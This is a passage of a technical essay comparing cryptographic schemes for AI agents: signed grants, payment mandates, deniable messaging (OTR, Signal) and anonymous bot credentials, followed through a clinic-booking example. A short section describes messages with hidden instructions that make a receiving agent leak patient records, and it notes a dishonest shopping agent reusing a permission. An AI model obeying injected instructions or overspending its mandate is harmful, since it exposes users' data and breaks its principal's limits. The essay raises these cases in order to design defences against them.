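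With this design, the judge has a grant signed with Ana's own key. Saavedra Martinez argues that responsibility is then shared, since the delegator signed the grant and the delegate chose to use it. But the design requires Ana to protect her key and replace it if she loses her phone. Organisations also use several incompatible credential formats. The architecture includes a component that translates between them, but the design is conceptual.

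### Binding Agent ID

Tokens and grants both depend on private keys, but a key does not show what software used it, so a thief could sign with a stolen key from a different program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by making the agent's code part of its identity. Its system, BAID, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program and registers it on a blockchain, along with a hash of the agent's settings and an identifier for its user. The user first passes an identity check that keeps their legal name off the blockchain.

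When the agent starts work, it produces a chain of zero-knowledge proofs. A camera captures the user's face, software turns the image into a list of 128 numbers, and the first proof shows that this list is sufficiently similar to a stored one without revealing either. The next proof shows that the agent's settings match the hash on the blockchain. After that, the agent proves at each turn of the task that the registered program ran correctly. Each new proof also verifies the one before it, so nobody can reorder or replace steps. If the agent consults a language model on another company's server, the proof also shows that the reply came from that server. Separately, the user signs a credential that states what the agent may do.

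Lin and colleagues tested a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip and 16 GB of memory. The face proof took 15 seconds to produce, the settings proof took 31 seconds, and each of three turns took between 38 and 40 seconds. If Ana's enquiry, booking and payment took one turn each, the proofs would add about 2 minutes 43 seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a large transfer, but it is long for an appointment. Checking took only 14 to 93 milliseconds. The proof grew with every turn and reached about 1.2 megabytes after the third.

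The guarantees are also narrower than the name suggests. The proof of a model's reply shows only where the reply came from, so the agent may still have followed bad advice from a genuine server. The face proof takes both lists of numbers as private inputs, so someone who had copied the stored list could apparently submit it as the new capture and get a perfect match, unless trusted camera hardware authenticated the image. BAID therefore gives better evidence about which program ran than about whether Ana was present.

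### Signed payment mandates

Payments need a record of what was bought and for how much, which Web Bot Auth does not require. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates this record with signed mandates. In the current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money.

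If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved. If the user will be absent, they approve "open" mandates in advance, which set limits on the purchase and contain the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

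The open mandates for Ana's booking might allow one appointment at this clinic before Friday for up to 250 euros. The clinic sends her agent a signed checkout for Tuesday with a 200-euro deposit. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a hash of the checkout, and the clinic verifies that the purchase is within Ana's limits. The clinic and the payment processor then issue receipts that contain hashes of the mandates. If the clinic later claims the deposit was 300 euros, Ana can produce the checkout it signed, which is evidence she would not have if only her agent's request had been signed.

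The split between mandates also protects some of Ana's privacy. Her card company receives a hash of the checkout and does not need to see the treatment. AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature scheme that produces a different signature each time, even for the same text. Otherwise, identical checkouts could produce identical hashes, and someone could collect checkouts for common treatments and compare their hashes with Ana's.

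AP2 requires signed mandates because it treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, but one important protection relies on the agent's cooperation. An agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent the agent from approving several purchases under a single permission. A dishonest agent could ignore it, and a merchant looking only at its own transaction might not notice. The payment network is better placed to detect this. Version 0.2 also excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not cover Ana's separate payment agent.

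AP2 also lets the party checking a mandate accept either a credential that belongs to the user or a list of trusted agent providers as the basis for believing that the user approved. If it relies on the list, the judge has the provider's word that Ana approved. Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard, is meant to provide stronger evidence. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often one protected by the user's device, according to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Even with that link, a signed limit of 250 euros does not show whether Ana meant the agent to make this particular booking.

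### Which schemes are in use

Web Bot Auth is already in commercial use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that this browser, which OpenAI hosts, signs its requests and gives chatgpt.com as its address. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host websites or filter their traffic, verify the signatures automatically.

AP2 is at an earlier stage, with a specification and sample code for card payments and digital currencies. Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent. A working group there, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing standards for purchases by agents. UCP, a shopping protocol designed to carry AP2 mandates, already includes a digest of the request body in its signatures.

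The table compares the schemes by what their cryptographic evidence can identify. An "agent instance" here means one particular agent rather than all the agents an operator runs.

| Scheme | Who holds the signing key | What is signed | Operator, agent instance or principal? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Operator | Site name or page address, and the key address; method, path and body digest are optional | Operator's web address; an agent instance only if it has its own key and address; not the principal | OpenAI signs; Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify |
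| OAuth tokens | Authorisation server; the agent may hold a key to prove that the token is its own | Permissions, expiry time and often the agent's key | Agent instance if the token names one; principal only on the server's word | OAuth is widely used; the AAP profile for agents is a draft |
| Delegation Grants with verifiable credentials | Principal, then each agent that delegates further | The limits at each step and proof that the sender controls its key | Principal's key and each agent's key; a legal name only if a credential supplies it | Conceptual design by Saavedra Martinez |
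| Binding Agent ID | Principal, for the permission credential; zero-knowledge proofs cover the running code | Permissions; the proofs cover the face match, settings and program | Registered agent and its principal's identifier, without a legal name | Prototype by Lin and colleagues |
| AP2 mandates | User or a trusted agent provider; the agent if the user is absent; the merchant for the checkout | Spending limits, the final purchase and the payment | Principal if the user has a credential, otherwise the provider; also the agent's key if the user is absent | Specification and sample code; FIDO standards in development |

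## The case for deniable messages, and how deniable authentication works

Web Bot Auth, signed grants and payment mandates all leave the clinic with evidence that it can show to other people. That evidence is useful for a deposit, but when Ana's agent asks about a treatment, the clinic needs to know who is asking and has no obvious need to prove it to anyone else. Deniable authentication lets the clinic verify who is asking without giving it proof it could show to others. The idea comes from research on chat between people, and its best-known statement is the 2004 paper in which Borisov and colleagues introduced Off-the-Record messaging, or OTR.

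### The argument from private conversation

Borisov and colleagues begin with two people, Alice and Bob, talking in person. Unless someone secretly records them, Bob's word is the only evidence of what Alice said. Online, a signature on Alice's message would convince anyone who obtained a copy that she wrote it, so her privacy would depend on Bob protecting his records for as long as he kept them.

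They add that this burden limits what Alice will feel comfortable saying. Many governments were giving digital signatures legal force at the time, which made the worry more pressing. They limit their conclusion to casual and social conversation, and consider signatures useful for contracts.

Encryption stops outsiders from using a signature on a message they can't read, but it doesn't seem to make deniability unnecessary, because the recipient's decrypted copy can leak. The clinic, for example, has to decrypt Ana's question to answer it, and will probably keep the text. Cryptographers argued about this on a mailing list in 2014. In *Value of deniability*, Andersen (2014) gave the example of haggling with a car dealership, which should not be able to hand other people an undeniable transcript. Eleanor Saitta answered that confidentiality had always been enough for such cases. Andersen replied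 that there will always be a copy somewhere that can leak, and that even the threat of a leak changes some negotiations. Deniability doesn't prevent leaks either, but it leaves the leaked text without proof of who wrote it.

### Off-the-Record messaging, step by step

Suppose Ana's agent and the clinic's agent talk over OTR.

1. **They agree on a secret.** They use a method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which starts from two public numbers, here the prime 23 and the base 5. Ana's agent picks a secret number, 6, and sends 5⁶ mod 23, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The clinic's agent picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19. Ana's agent then computes 19⁶ mod 23 and the clinic's agent computes 8¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 2, because both have worked out 5⁶ˣ¹⁵ mod 23. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs the 6 or the 15 to get any further. With numbers this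 small, trial and error will find them. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, for which no practical method is known on ordinary computers.

2. **They sign the numbers they exchanged.** Otherwise an attacker in the middle could substitute numbers of their own. Ana's agent signs the 8 and the clinic's agent signs the 19, each with its long-term key. OTR uses no other signatures. Anyone can verify that Ana's agent chose the 8, but this reveals nothing about what it went on to say.

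3. **They encrypt and authenticate each message.** Both agents hash the shared secret to get an encryption key, then hash the encryption key to get a MAC key. Ana's agent sends its encrypted question with a MAC, which convinces the clinic's agent but gives it no proof to show anyone else. Since the MAC key comes from the encryption key, a thief who obtains the encryption key and reads the message could also have forged it.

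4. **They keep changing keys.** Messages carry new Diffie-Hellman numbers, and the agents delete old secrets as the conversation moves on. Someone who recorded the encrypted traffic and seizes the clinic's computer a month later will not find the keys to decrypt it. This property is called forward secrecy.

5. **They publish old MAC keys.** Once Ana's agent knows that the clinic has received every message authenticated with a certain key, it includes that key in a later message for anyone to see. The clinic has already done its checks and no longer needs the key to be secret. But from now on an outsider can also produce valid MACs with it, so a valid MAC on an old message no longer narrows the author down to Ana's agent and the clinic's.

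If the last step happened too early, an attacker could use the key to forge a message that the clinic would still accept.

OTR also encrypts messages in a way that makes them easy to alter. Each bit of the encrypted message corresponds to one bit of the original, so flipping one flips the other. The digits 2 and 3 differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, so someone who guesses where "200 euros" appears can change it to "300 euros" without the encryption key. Once the MAC key is public, they can also give the altered message a valid MAC. This would be a flaw in most systems, but in OTR it supports Ana's claim that somebody else could have written the text.

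### Denying the content and denying the conversation

The signature on the number 8 still shows that Ana's agent prepared to talk to someone over OTR, and network records may show whom. Leiken and Park, in *On the Credibility of Deniable Communication in Court*, distinguish transcript deniability, which lets people disavow what they said, from conversation deniability, which lets them disavow having written or sent the messages at all. OTR mainly aims for transcript deniability. Borisov and colleagues accepted this limit because chat networks of the time made it hard to hide who was talking, and they pointed readers who wanted more deniability to SKEME, an earlier protocol that avoids signatures entirely. The difference could matter to Ana because, if the clinic treats addiction, the mere fact that her agent contacted it is sensitive.

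The Signal protocol, which WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger also use, lets the person who starts a conversation do so without signing anything. In its original key agreement, X3DH, a recipient uploads several public keys to a server in advance so that others can write to it while it is offline. Ana's agent makes a fresh key pair for the conversation and performs three Diffie-Hellman computations:

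- its long-term key with the clinic's medium-term key, which assures the clinic that it is talking to Ana's agent;
- its fresh key with the clinic's long-term key, which assures Ana's agent that it is talking to the clinic;
- its fresh key with the clinic's medium-term key, which protects the conversation if someone later steals both long-term keys.

Ana's agent adds a fourth computation if the clinic has a one-time key available, then hashes the results into a session key. The clinic gets the same results from its own secrets and the agent's public keys. But the clinic could have made up the "fresh" key and done all the computations alone, so it could have fabricated the entire conversation, including the opening message.

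Signal began replacing X3DH with PQXDH in 2023 to protect today's messages from future quantum computers. Cryptographers disagree about whether the change weakened deniability. Fiedler and Janson, in *A Deniability Analysis of Signal’s Initial Handshake PQXDH*, found that it did, because PQXDH adds a signature on one of the keys. Katsumata, Niot and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Deniability Analysis of Signal Handshake Protocols*, found that both versions reach the highest level of deniability in their model as long as one-time keys have not run out. They attribute the difference to what each analysis requires a user to be able to deny. Fiedler and Janson include the uploading of keys, which shows that someone uses Signal at all, while Katsumata and colleagues consider only particular conversations. Ana has no reason to hide that she has a messaging agent, so she only needs to be able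 to deny particular conversations, but a dissident in a country that bans Signal also needs to be able to deny using it.

Katsumata and colleagues also identify a weakness when one-time keys run out. The recipient deletes each one-time secret immediately after use, but keeps a reusable "last-resort" secret until it next uploads a batch of keys. Someone who seizes the device before then can use that secret to help prove to outsiders that a conversation took place. A clinic's agent probably hears from more strangers than a person's phone does, so it would have to upload new keys more often.

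### The simulation test

Cryptographers define deniability with a thought experiment. They imagine a program called a simulator, which does not have the sender's secrets and tries to produce fake evidence of a conversation. A protocol is deniable if some efficient simulator can do this so well that a judge cannot tell the fake from the real thing. The judge in this definition is also a program, D, which outputs 1 when it considers the evidence real. For every efficient D, the definition requires that

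|Pr[D(real evidence) = 1] − Pr[D(simulated evidence) = 1]| ≈ 0

where "≈ 0" means too small to be of any use.

A plain signature fails this test because D can check it with Ana's agent's public key. Real evidence always passes that check, and a simulator without the private key almost never produces a signature that does, so the difference is close to 1. A MAC passes the test because the clinic has the shared key and can act as the simulator itself.

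The reasoning comes from zero-knowledge proofs, as *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (Atashpendar, 2019) explains. If the clinic could have produced a transcript by itself, the transcript is no evidence that Ana's agent took part. *Deniable Authentication and Key Exchange* (Di Raimondo, Gennaro and Krawczyk, 2006) extended the definition from authenticated messages to key exchange, so that it could be applied to protocols like Signal's.

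Deniability is harder to prove if the accuser is dishonest from the start. The clinic can fabricate a Signal conversation only if it knows the secrets behind its own public keys. To trap Ana, it could upload a public key copied from elsewhere, whose secret it does not know. In what they believe is the first formal study of Signal's deniability, Vatandas, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) found that a proof requires strong mathematical assumptions. Roughly, the assumptions are that anyone who produces certain numbers must know the secrets behind them. Collins, Colombo and Huguenin-Dumittan, in *Real-World Deniability in Messaging*, object that such a proof shows that a simulator, a program that could fake the conversation, exists without showing how to build it. Ana could then cite a theorem that the evidence could be fake, but would have no program to demonstrate it.

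Katsumata and colleagues argue that the usual test is stricter than necessary in another way. Suppose a pattern appears in 55 per cent of real transcripts and 50 per cent of simulated ones. D can use the pattern to tell them apart slightly better than chance, so the protocol fails. But Ana only has to argue that someone could have faked the record, and a fake would show the pattern almost as often as a real transcript. Their relaxed test allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor close to 1, in this case 1.1. Relaxing the test let them build compact deniable signatures from Falcon, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

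### Judges who watch the conversation

The strength of the guarantee also depends on when the judge becomes involved. An offline judge sees the evidence after the conversation ends. An online judge, which Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2009) introduced, works with one of the parties during the conversation.

OTR does not protect Ana against an online judge. Suppose the judge picks the secret number 15 and gives the clinic only the public number, 19. The clinic signs the 19 and passes it to Ana's agent as its own. The judge can then compute the secret shared with Ana's agent, but the clinic cannot. When a message arrives with a valid MAC, the judge knows that the clinic could not have made it, so it must have come from Ana's agent. The judge still cannot prove this to anyone else, because the judge could have forged the message with the same key.

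In *Improved Strongly Deniable Authenticated Key Exchanges for Secure Messaging* (2018), Unger and Goldberg designed protocols that resist both kinds of judge. Messaging apps had not adopted earlier protocols of this strength, and Collins and colleagues doubt that apps need them. Courts usually examine past events. A judge who could watch a live conversation would not need cryptography, since the clinic could ask Ana something only she would know.

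That is persuasive for human judges, but hardware can play the same role without anyone watching. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* describes a 2019 prototype in which a secure chip certifies the messages that a Signal user receives. The resulting transcript can convince strangers, and the sender cannot detect that it is being certified. Agents often run in data centres, where such chips are readily available, so this may be a greater threat to them than to people using phones.

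### Deniable encryption is a different tool

Deniable authentication protects Ana if the clinic, or someone who has stolen its records, reveals what she wrote. If someone has recorded the encrypted message and demands the key, deniable encryption protects her by letting her hand over a false key, or other false secrets, that make the recording appear to contain a harmless message.

Suppose each treatment has a one-digit code, and Ana's agent encrypts code 2 by adding a secret key, 7, and sending 9. If somebody forces Ana to reveal the key, she can say it was 4, which makes the code 5, a routine check-up. This works because the key is as long as the message and is used only once. Everyday encryption uses a short key for long messages, so a second key that produces sensible text almost never exists. Atashpendar describes a general solution called a "faking algorithm", which takes a real message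 and its random inputs and finds false inputs that would produce the same encrypted text.

Chakraborti, Suciu and Sion (2022), in *Wink*, give the example of two people who use deniable encryption to make a discussion of a protest look like plans to attend a sports event. They consider the leading techniques for this impractical. Deniable encryption also can't help Ana if the clinic reveals the text itself. Deniable authentication is a more realistic basis for agents' messages, since billions of people already use apps built on it.

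### From people's chats to agents' messages

No one appears to have published a proposal to make AI agents' messages deniable by default, so the case for it is inferred from arguments about other kinds of messages. The nearest precedent is a rule for an older kind of software agent, which stores and presents a person's digital credentials. Under this rule, set out by Hardman (2019) in *Aries RFC 0049*, messages are deniable unless a developer deliberately chooses to sign them. Hardman warned that too much signing leaves a "digital exhaust" that harms privacy in the long run, and argued that someone who shares a secret should keep control over whether others can verify it. The later standard, the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIDComm Messaging v2.x Editor’s Draft*, is more neutral and requires support for both deniable and signed messages.

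Among proposals for today's AI agents, *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (Dangol, 2026) comes closest to deniable messaging. It examines A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different companies delegate tasks to one another, and rates the protocol's current connections as weak on deniability. It proposes a more private type of connection that agents could opt into.

Other recent work favors attributable messages. Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, would have agents sign their messages to each other, so that each recipient has lasting evidence of what the other agent asserted. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines "agent nonrepudiation" as a property of records that can cover messages as well as actions. If a message is in a record with this property, nobody, including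 the agent's operator, can later deny or alter it without a checker noticing.

Suppose thieves steal the clinic's records, including the medical question Ana's agent sent, and offer them for sale. If the agent signed the question with a key known to be Ana's, a buyer can confirm that it is genuine without trusting the thieves. If the agent used OTR, the buyer has only text that the thieves could have changed or invented.

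Chapman's design instead tries to protect Ana by having each signed message state what the recipient may use it for and when it expires. If the clinic misuses her question, she can prove that it knew the terms. But the same signature also proves to anyone who receives the misused copy that the question came from her. Ana could avoid this by leaving her question unsigned and having the clinic sign a promise about how it will use her data.

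Jain and colleagues connect deniable messages with generative AI. They expect that as persuasive machine-made text spreads, people will rely more on verification before they act on what they read. If so, signing private messages becomes riskier, because a signed leak would stand out as genuine. People would have a reason to doubt an unsigned leak, since anyone can now generate a plausible conversation between Ana and a clinic in seconds. Signing adds this risk only if people do doubt unsigned messages, and courts and participants in user studies often have not.

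Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that deniability depends on the third party not trusting the recipient. An insurer that trusts the clinic will believe its records with or without a signature. Deniability therefore gives Ana more protection against thieves and data brokers than against organisations that already trust the clinic.

Suppose Ana's agent tells a landlord's agent that she would pay 1,100 euros a month if the lease started in June. If Ana's agent signs this offer, the landlord's agent can show it to another applicant's agent as proof of a rival bid, whereas with a deniable offer the other applicant has only the landlord's word that the bid is real. This difference could matter more for agents than for people, because an agent can negotiate with dozens of parties at once and check every signature it receives.

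Ana may sometimes want a signed offer herself, since proof that one landlord offered her a lower rent would help her bargain with another. Hardman's rule lets whoever makes the offer decide whether to sign it, which seems fair because the proof reveals that person's position. The other side can ask for a signature and walk away if it doesn't get one.

An employee might use an agent to pass information about their company to a journalist, who needs to know that each message comes from the same source. If the agent signs its messages and investigators later obtain the journalist's records, they can test the signatures against any suspect's key. The source needs to be able to deny the contact as well as the content, because evidence of contact may be all the employer needs. Katsumata and colleagues mention whistleblowers for this reason. With deniable messages, however, the journalist cannot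 prove to an editor what the source said and has to vouch for it.

The source would need other protection too, since deniability does not hide traffic. Dangol simulated agents carrying out eight kinds of task over encrypted connections. A program given only the endpoints and the timing, size and direction of messages identified the task 99 per cent of the time, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. It was right 70 per cent of the time when given only the first tenth of the messages. When the agents used new identifiers for each interaction and disguised the size and timing of messages, accuracy fell to 42 per cent. Real traffic may give different figures, but the source's employer might become suspicious without reading or authenticating anything. The company that runs the source's agent may also keep logs.

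### Does deniability shelter wrongdoers?

One objection to deniability is that it leaves victims without proof when an agent lies to or threatens them. If the clinic's agent tells Ana that the deposit is refundable and the clinic later denies it, an OTR transcript gives her no cryptographic proof of what the agent said. This could hurt her more than the clinic, because a judge may be more likely to believe a business's records than a patient's.

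Deniability removes only one kind of evidence. Leiken and Park expect courts to keep admitting deniable messages, just as they admit letters and testimony that someone could have faked. Without a signature, a court has to consider who produced the transcript, how they obtained it and whether other evidence supports it. Leiken and Park still think deniable communication is valuable for privacy and free expression.

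The main answer is that agents could ask questions and discuss options deniably, but sign acts with effects outside the conversation, such as payments, bookings, contracts and consent. Hardman draws a similar line, arguing that a borrower should sign for a loan because the lender will need to prove to others who took on the debt. Under this rule, the clinic would have proof of the deposit, the part of the exchange that it and Ana are most likely to dispute.

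However, the distinction between messages and acts is less clear for agents than for people. When a person asks a receptionist whether Tuesday is free, nothing happens until somebody decides to act. Dangol points out that messages between agents often trigger actions directly, without a human reviewing each step. The clinic's agent might respond to the same question by holding the Tuesday slot and turning another patient away. Whether a message counts as an act then depends on the recipient's software, which the sender may know nothing about.

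Earlier messages can also determine what a later act means. If Ana's agent signs "agreed, on the terms we discussed", the signature is of little use unless someone can prove what those terms were. The signed message should therefore restate them, including whether the deposit is refundable. It still will not record everything that influenced Ana. The clinic's agent may have persuaded her to book by saying that most patients recover within a week, a claim that would never appear in a booking.

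The hardest case is a message that is itself an attack. Text that looks like a question can contain hidden instructions that make another agent misbehave, for instance by sending out other patients' records. An attacker has no reason to classify such a message as an act and sign it.

The recipient can deal with much of this by limiting what it will do without a signature. The clinic could let its agent answer general questions over a deniable channel, while ordinary code outside the language model rejects any request to book, charge or release records that lacks a valid signature. This protects the clinic, because an attacker would have to sign before getting anything of value. Ana would still be exposed to false statements, so before she pays, her agent would have to ask the clinic's agent to sign any claim she intends to rely on, such as a promised refund.

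## The case for agents that prove permission without revealing identity

Deniable authentication limits what the clinic can prove about Ana, but the clinic still knows that she asked about the treatment. Often it doesn't need to know that, and may only need to know that somebody has vetted the agent and that the agent will not flood its server with requests. Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority to act without knowing who gave it that authority. Advocates of anonymous but authorised agents want to build on this by letting an agent prove what it is allowed to do while withholding its principal's name and any lasting identifier.

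### What a lasting identifier reveals

Flanagan imagines someone using an agent to look for a new contract without current clients finding out, search for affordable housing, manage a medical condition, and work out whether they can afford to retire. Each service might learn only about its own errand. But if the agent shows all of them the same identifier, anyone who combines their records can tell that one person is ill, short of money and about to leave a client. Using a random number instead of a name does not prevent this, because the combined errands may be enough to identify the person.

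The records would contain a person's goals and constraints as well as their visits, as in the example of the flight to a secret job interview. Flanagan adds that agents' interactions can show which decisions a person was willing to delegate.

In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's browsing reveals to an internet provider, which can see the names of the websites but not the pages. The research agents they studied visited 70 to 140 websites for a single question. To test profiling, the researchers used synthetic people with 32 traits each and had an agent research questions for them over seven sessions. A language model then guessed the traits from the record of websites visited. After three sessions, it scored above 0.7 out of 1 on 6 to 10 traits for most people. After seven, it usually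 reached that score on 12 to 14 traits, and at most 19. Health insurance and employment status were among the easiest to guess, and it guessed religion and political views well above chance.

Real users might give away less, because the researchers deliberately built five traits per person into the questions. The increase between three and seven sessions matters most here, because an observer must link the sessions to benefit from it. An internet provider can link them by the customer's network address. Websites that receive the same agent identifier could also link them, and would know which pages the agent opened. In a separate test, Jeong and colleagues gave the model page addresses instead of website names, and it reconstructed users' questions more accurately, with its similarity score rising from 0.49 to 0.62.

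Identification also makes it easier to exclude particular agents. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, give as examples a government site that blocks bots tracking law enforcement, a housing site that blocks bots checking for discrimination, and a shop that blocks price-comparison bots. In each case the site's operator has a reason to block the bot, but the public may benefit from its work.

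A site could avoid tracking individuals by asking only which company operates an agent, as Web Bot Auth allows. But if one of that operator's users attacks the site, blocking the operator also blocks all its honest users. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes this problem but calls identifying each user to the site "an unacceptable privacy risk". It instead proposes limits that apply to each user without revealing who the user is.

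### How Anonymous Bot Authentication works

Rescorla and Barnes have designed such a system for web agents. It relies on an "anchor", an organisation that vets agents and vouches for them. Suppose Ana's agent wants to use the clinic's website.

1. **The anchor vets the agent.** It might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. If the agent meets its policy, the anchor signs an endorsement, which the agent keeps. The anchor may know that the agent belongs to Ana.

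2. **The agent proves that it has an endorsement.** On its first visit, it sends the clinic a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement from this anchor. The clinic never sees the endorsement itself, so it could not identify Ana by comparing records with the anchor.

3. **The clinic checks a nullifier.** Without this step, the agent could repeat its proof and collect as many credentials as it liked. A nullifier is a value that reveals reuse without revealing the user. In simplified form, the agent computes N = H(s, site, period), where H is a hash function, s is a secret tied to the endorsement, "site" is the clinic's domain name and "period" is, say, the current week. The proof shows that the agent computed N correctly. If the agent comes back that week for another credential, it has to send the same N, and the clinic refuses. At a different website N is different, so the two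 sites cannot use it to match their visitors.

4. **The clinic issues a credential with a usage limit.** The limit might be 100 requests. The clinic has to give the same limit to every agent with an endorsement from this anchor, because it has no way to tell them apart.

5. **The agent spends the credential.** With each request, it proves that it has enough uses left and reveals a one-time number, which the clinic records so that nobody can use the same credential twice. The clinic then issues a replacement with one use fewer.

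In the last step, the clinic could track Ana's agent if the agent had to show how many uses remained. An agent that had 63 left on Monday would be easy to recognise when it returned with 62. Rescorla and Barnes therefore use a scheme called Anonymous Credit Tokens, which keeps the number hidden even while the clinic reduces it. The agent proves only that the number is in the permitted range, by showing that it can be written with a fixed number of binary digits, as 12 can be written with four digits as 1100. A negative number cannot be written this way, so an agent that has overspent cannot produce the proof.

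Cloudflare tested these tokens with a limit of 1,000 uses. For each use, the client took about 1.7 milliseconds to prepare the token and sent about 1.9 kilobytes, and the server took about 1.8 milliseconds to check it. The general-purpose proof in step 2 takes much more computation, but the agent needs it only once per site in each period.

The system is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. It builds on a more general design by engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, described in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026). The two designs are not yet fully compatible. Rescorla and Barnes note that MoLE's nullifier does not appear to include the site's name, which might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

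### Three agents with 100 requests each

Suppose the anchor has endorsed three agents, belonging to Ana, Ben and Carla, and the clinic allows each agent 100 requests a week. Ana's agent makes 12 requests, Ben's makes 100 and Carla's makes 38.

The clinic sees three nullifiers, issues three credentials and receives 150 valid requests. From the credentials alone, it can't tell whether the three agents made 12, 100 and 38 requests or 50 each. It also can't tell whether the same agent asked about a treatment on Monday and parking on Thursday.

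When Ben's agent tries to make a 101st request, it cannot prove that it has a use left. If it asks for a new credential, the clinic recognises the nullifier and refuses. Together the three agents can make at most 300 requests that week, and Ben's agent cannot use up the others' share. A single limit for all the anchor's customers would not give this protection. It would also be hard to set, since an anchor might have thousands of customers, only a few of whom ever visit the clinic.

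### What websites can and cannot do with it

According to Rescorla and Barnes, a site can still limit the number of requests from each agent, distinguish vetted agents from unvetted traffic, and admit only agents that meet a condition, such as working for a non-profit organisation or belonging to a payment scheme. It may also be able to serve different content to agents and people, depending on whether anchors keep the two groups separate. None of this depends on an agent's network address, which may change or be shared.

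The site never learns that two requests came from the same agent, so it cannot keep lists of individual agents to allow or block, audit what one agent did over time, or build up a reputation for it. The anchor has to assess agents instead. Rescorla and Barnes accept these losses because a site that could block an individual abusive agent could also block one that was checking the site for discrimination.

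A site can still reject an entire anchor. If every agent that monitors housing sites uses the same specialist anchor, a landlord can exclude them all at once. These agents are safer with an anchor that also serves customers the landlord wants to keep.

The system also proves less about a request than a signed grant does. The clinic learns that the agent belongs to a vetted group, but not that its principal approved this particular action. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a more specific guarantee, in which an agent proves in zero knowledge that a particular request satisfies a particular policy. Ana's agent might prove that her insurance covers the treatment without revealing her diagnosis.

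But their design does not make the agent anonymous in the same sense. Each proof comes with a public identifier for the agent, which their prototype computes by hashing the agent's secret key. The identifier stays the same until the key changes, so a service can link all the requests the agent makes with that key. A product that advertises "zero-knowledge authorisation" may hide Ana's diagnosis but still let services track her agent.

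### How many agents could have sent the request

In Anonymous Bot Authentication, an agent's anonymity set is normally all the agents with credentials from the same anchor. If 9,000 agents share one anchor, the clinic learns only that the request came from one of the 9,000. If the same agents are spread evenly over thirty anchors, each has an anonymity set of 300. With the anchor that endorsed only Ana, Ben and Carla, the clinic would have a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and a better chance if it knew something about their habits. For example, Ben's agent made 100 of the 150 requests, so if the clinic knew that his agent was the busiest, it could attribute every request to Ben and be right two times in three.

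A small anchor's name can also reveal something about its customers, such as an illness if the anchor endorses only agents that work for kidney patients. In MoLE, an agent proves that its endorsement comes from one of the anchors a site accepts without revealing which one. If the site accepts thirty anchors, Ana's agent would again be one of 9,000 possible agents. This works only if the site gives all thirty anchors the same usage limit, and it doesn't help if the site accepts only one anchor.

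A dishonest site or anchor can deliberately shrink the group. Rescorla and Barnes describe an anchor that signs each customer's endorsement with a different key, so that the key identifies the customer. A site could also show different visitors different lists of accepted anchors and watch which lists they can satisfy. Schlesinger and colleagues want keys and lists to be published so that every client can check that it sees the same ones as other clients. They also suggest that makers of client software could block the use of an anchor's endorsements until enough clients hold them.

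Timing is harder to control. If an agent obtains a credential and uses it right away, the site can guess that the same agent did both. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that clients avoid using a credential immediately after receiving it if they have already kept the site waiting. An agent can also collect endorsements in advance, because if it contacted an anchor on the way to a site, the anchor and the site could compare times.

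The credential does not hide what the agent reveals in other ways. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges that sites can still link visits through network addresses, cookies, accounts and timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes another risk, in the connection between the agent and its user. An eavesdropper on that connection can recognise which agents someone uses from patterns in the encrypted traffic, and can infer personal attributes from that use over time.

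An agent's choices can also reveal private information about its user. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that a hostile website could infer what a user had asked from what the agent chose to look at. They tested four agents on 500 questions and 378 turns of conversation. Their reconstructions of the questions had an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means recovering every concept and adding no wrong ones. Their profiles of users scored 0.80. Four existing defences changed the results by less than 0.03, because the agents had not sent any sensitive text for a filter to catch.

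Anonymous credentials would not have protected the individual questions, but they could make profiles harder to build, since an attacker has to link several interactions to the same person. Liang and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent downloads a fixed amount of material regardless of the user's private information, then chooses what to read on its own machine. This reduced both scores to 0.39. An agent that needs to hide its purpose therefore has to change how it browses as well as how it proves permission.

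### Who would act as an anchor

Larger anchors give agents better anonymity but have more control over who can use the web. Rescorla and Barnes hope that a small number of credentials will be enough for most sites, either because there are few anchors or because sites settle on a few common policies. They think the worst outcome would be for agents to routinely encounter sites that require a credential from yet another anchor. They model independent anchors on the web's certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites.

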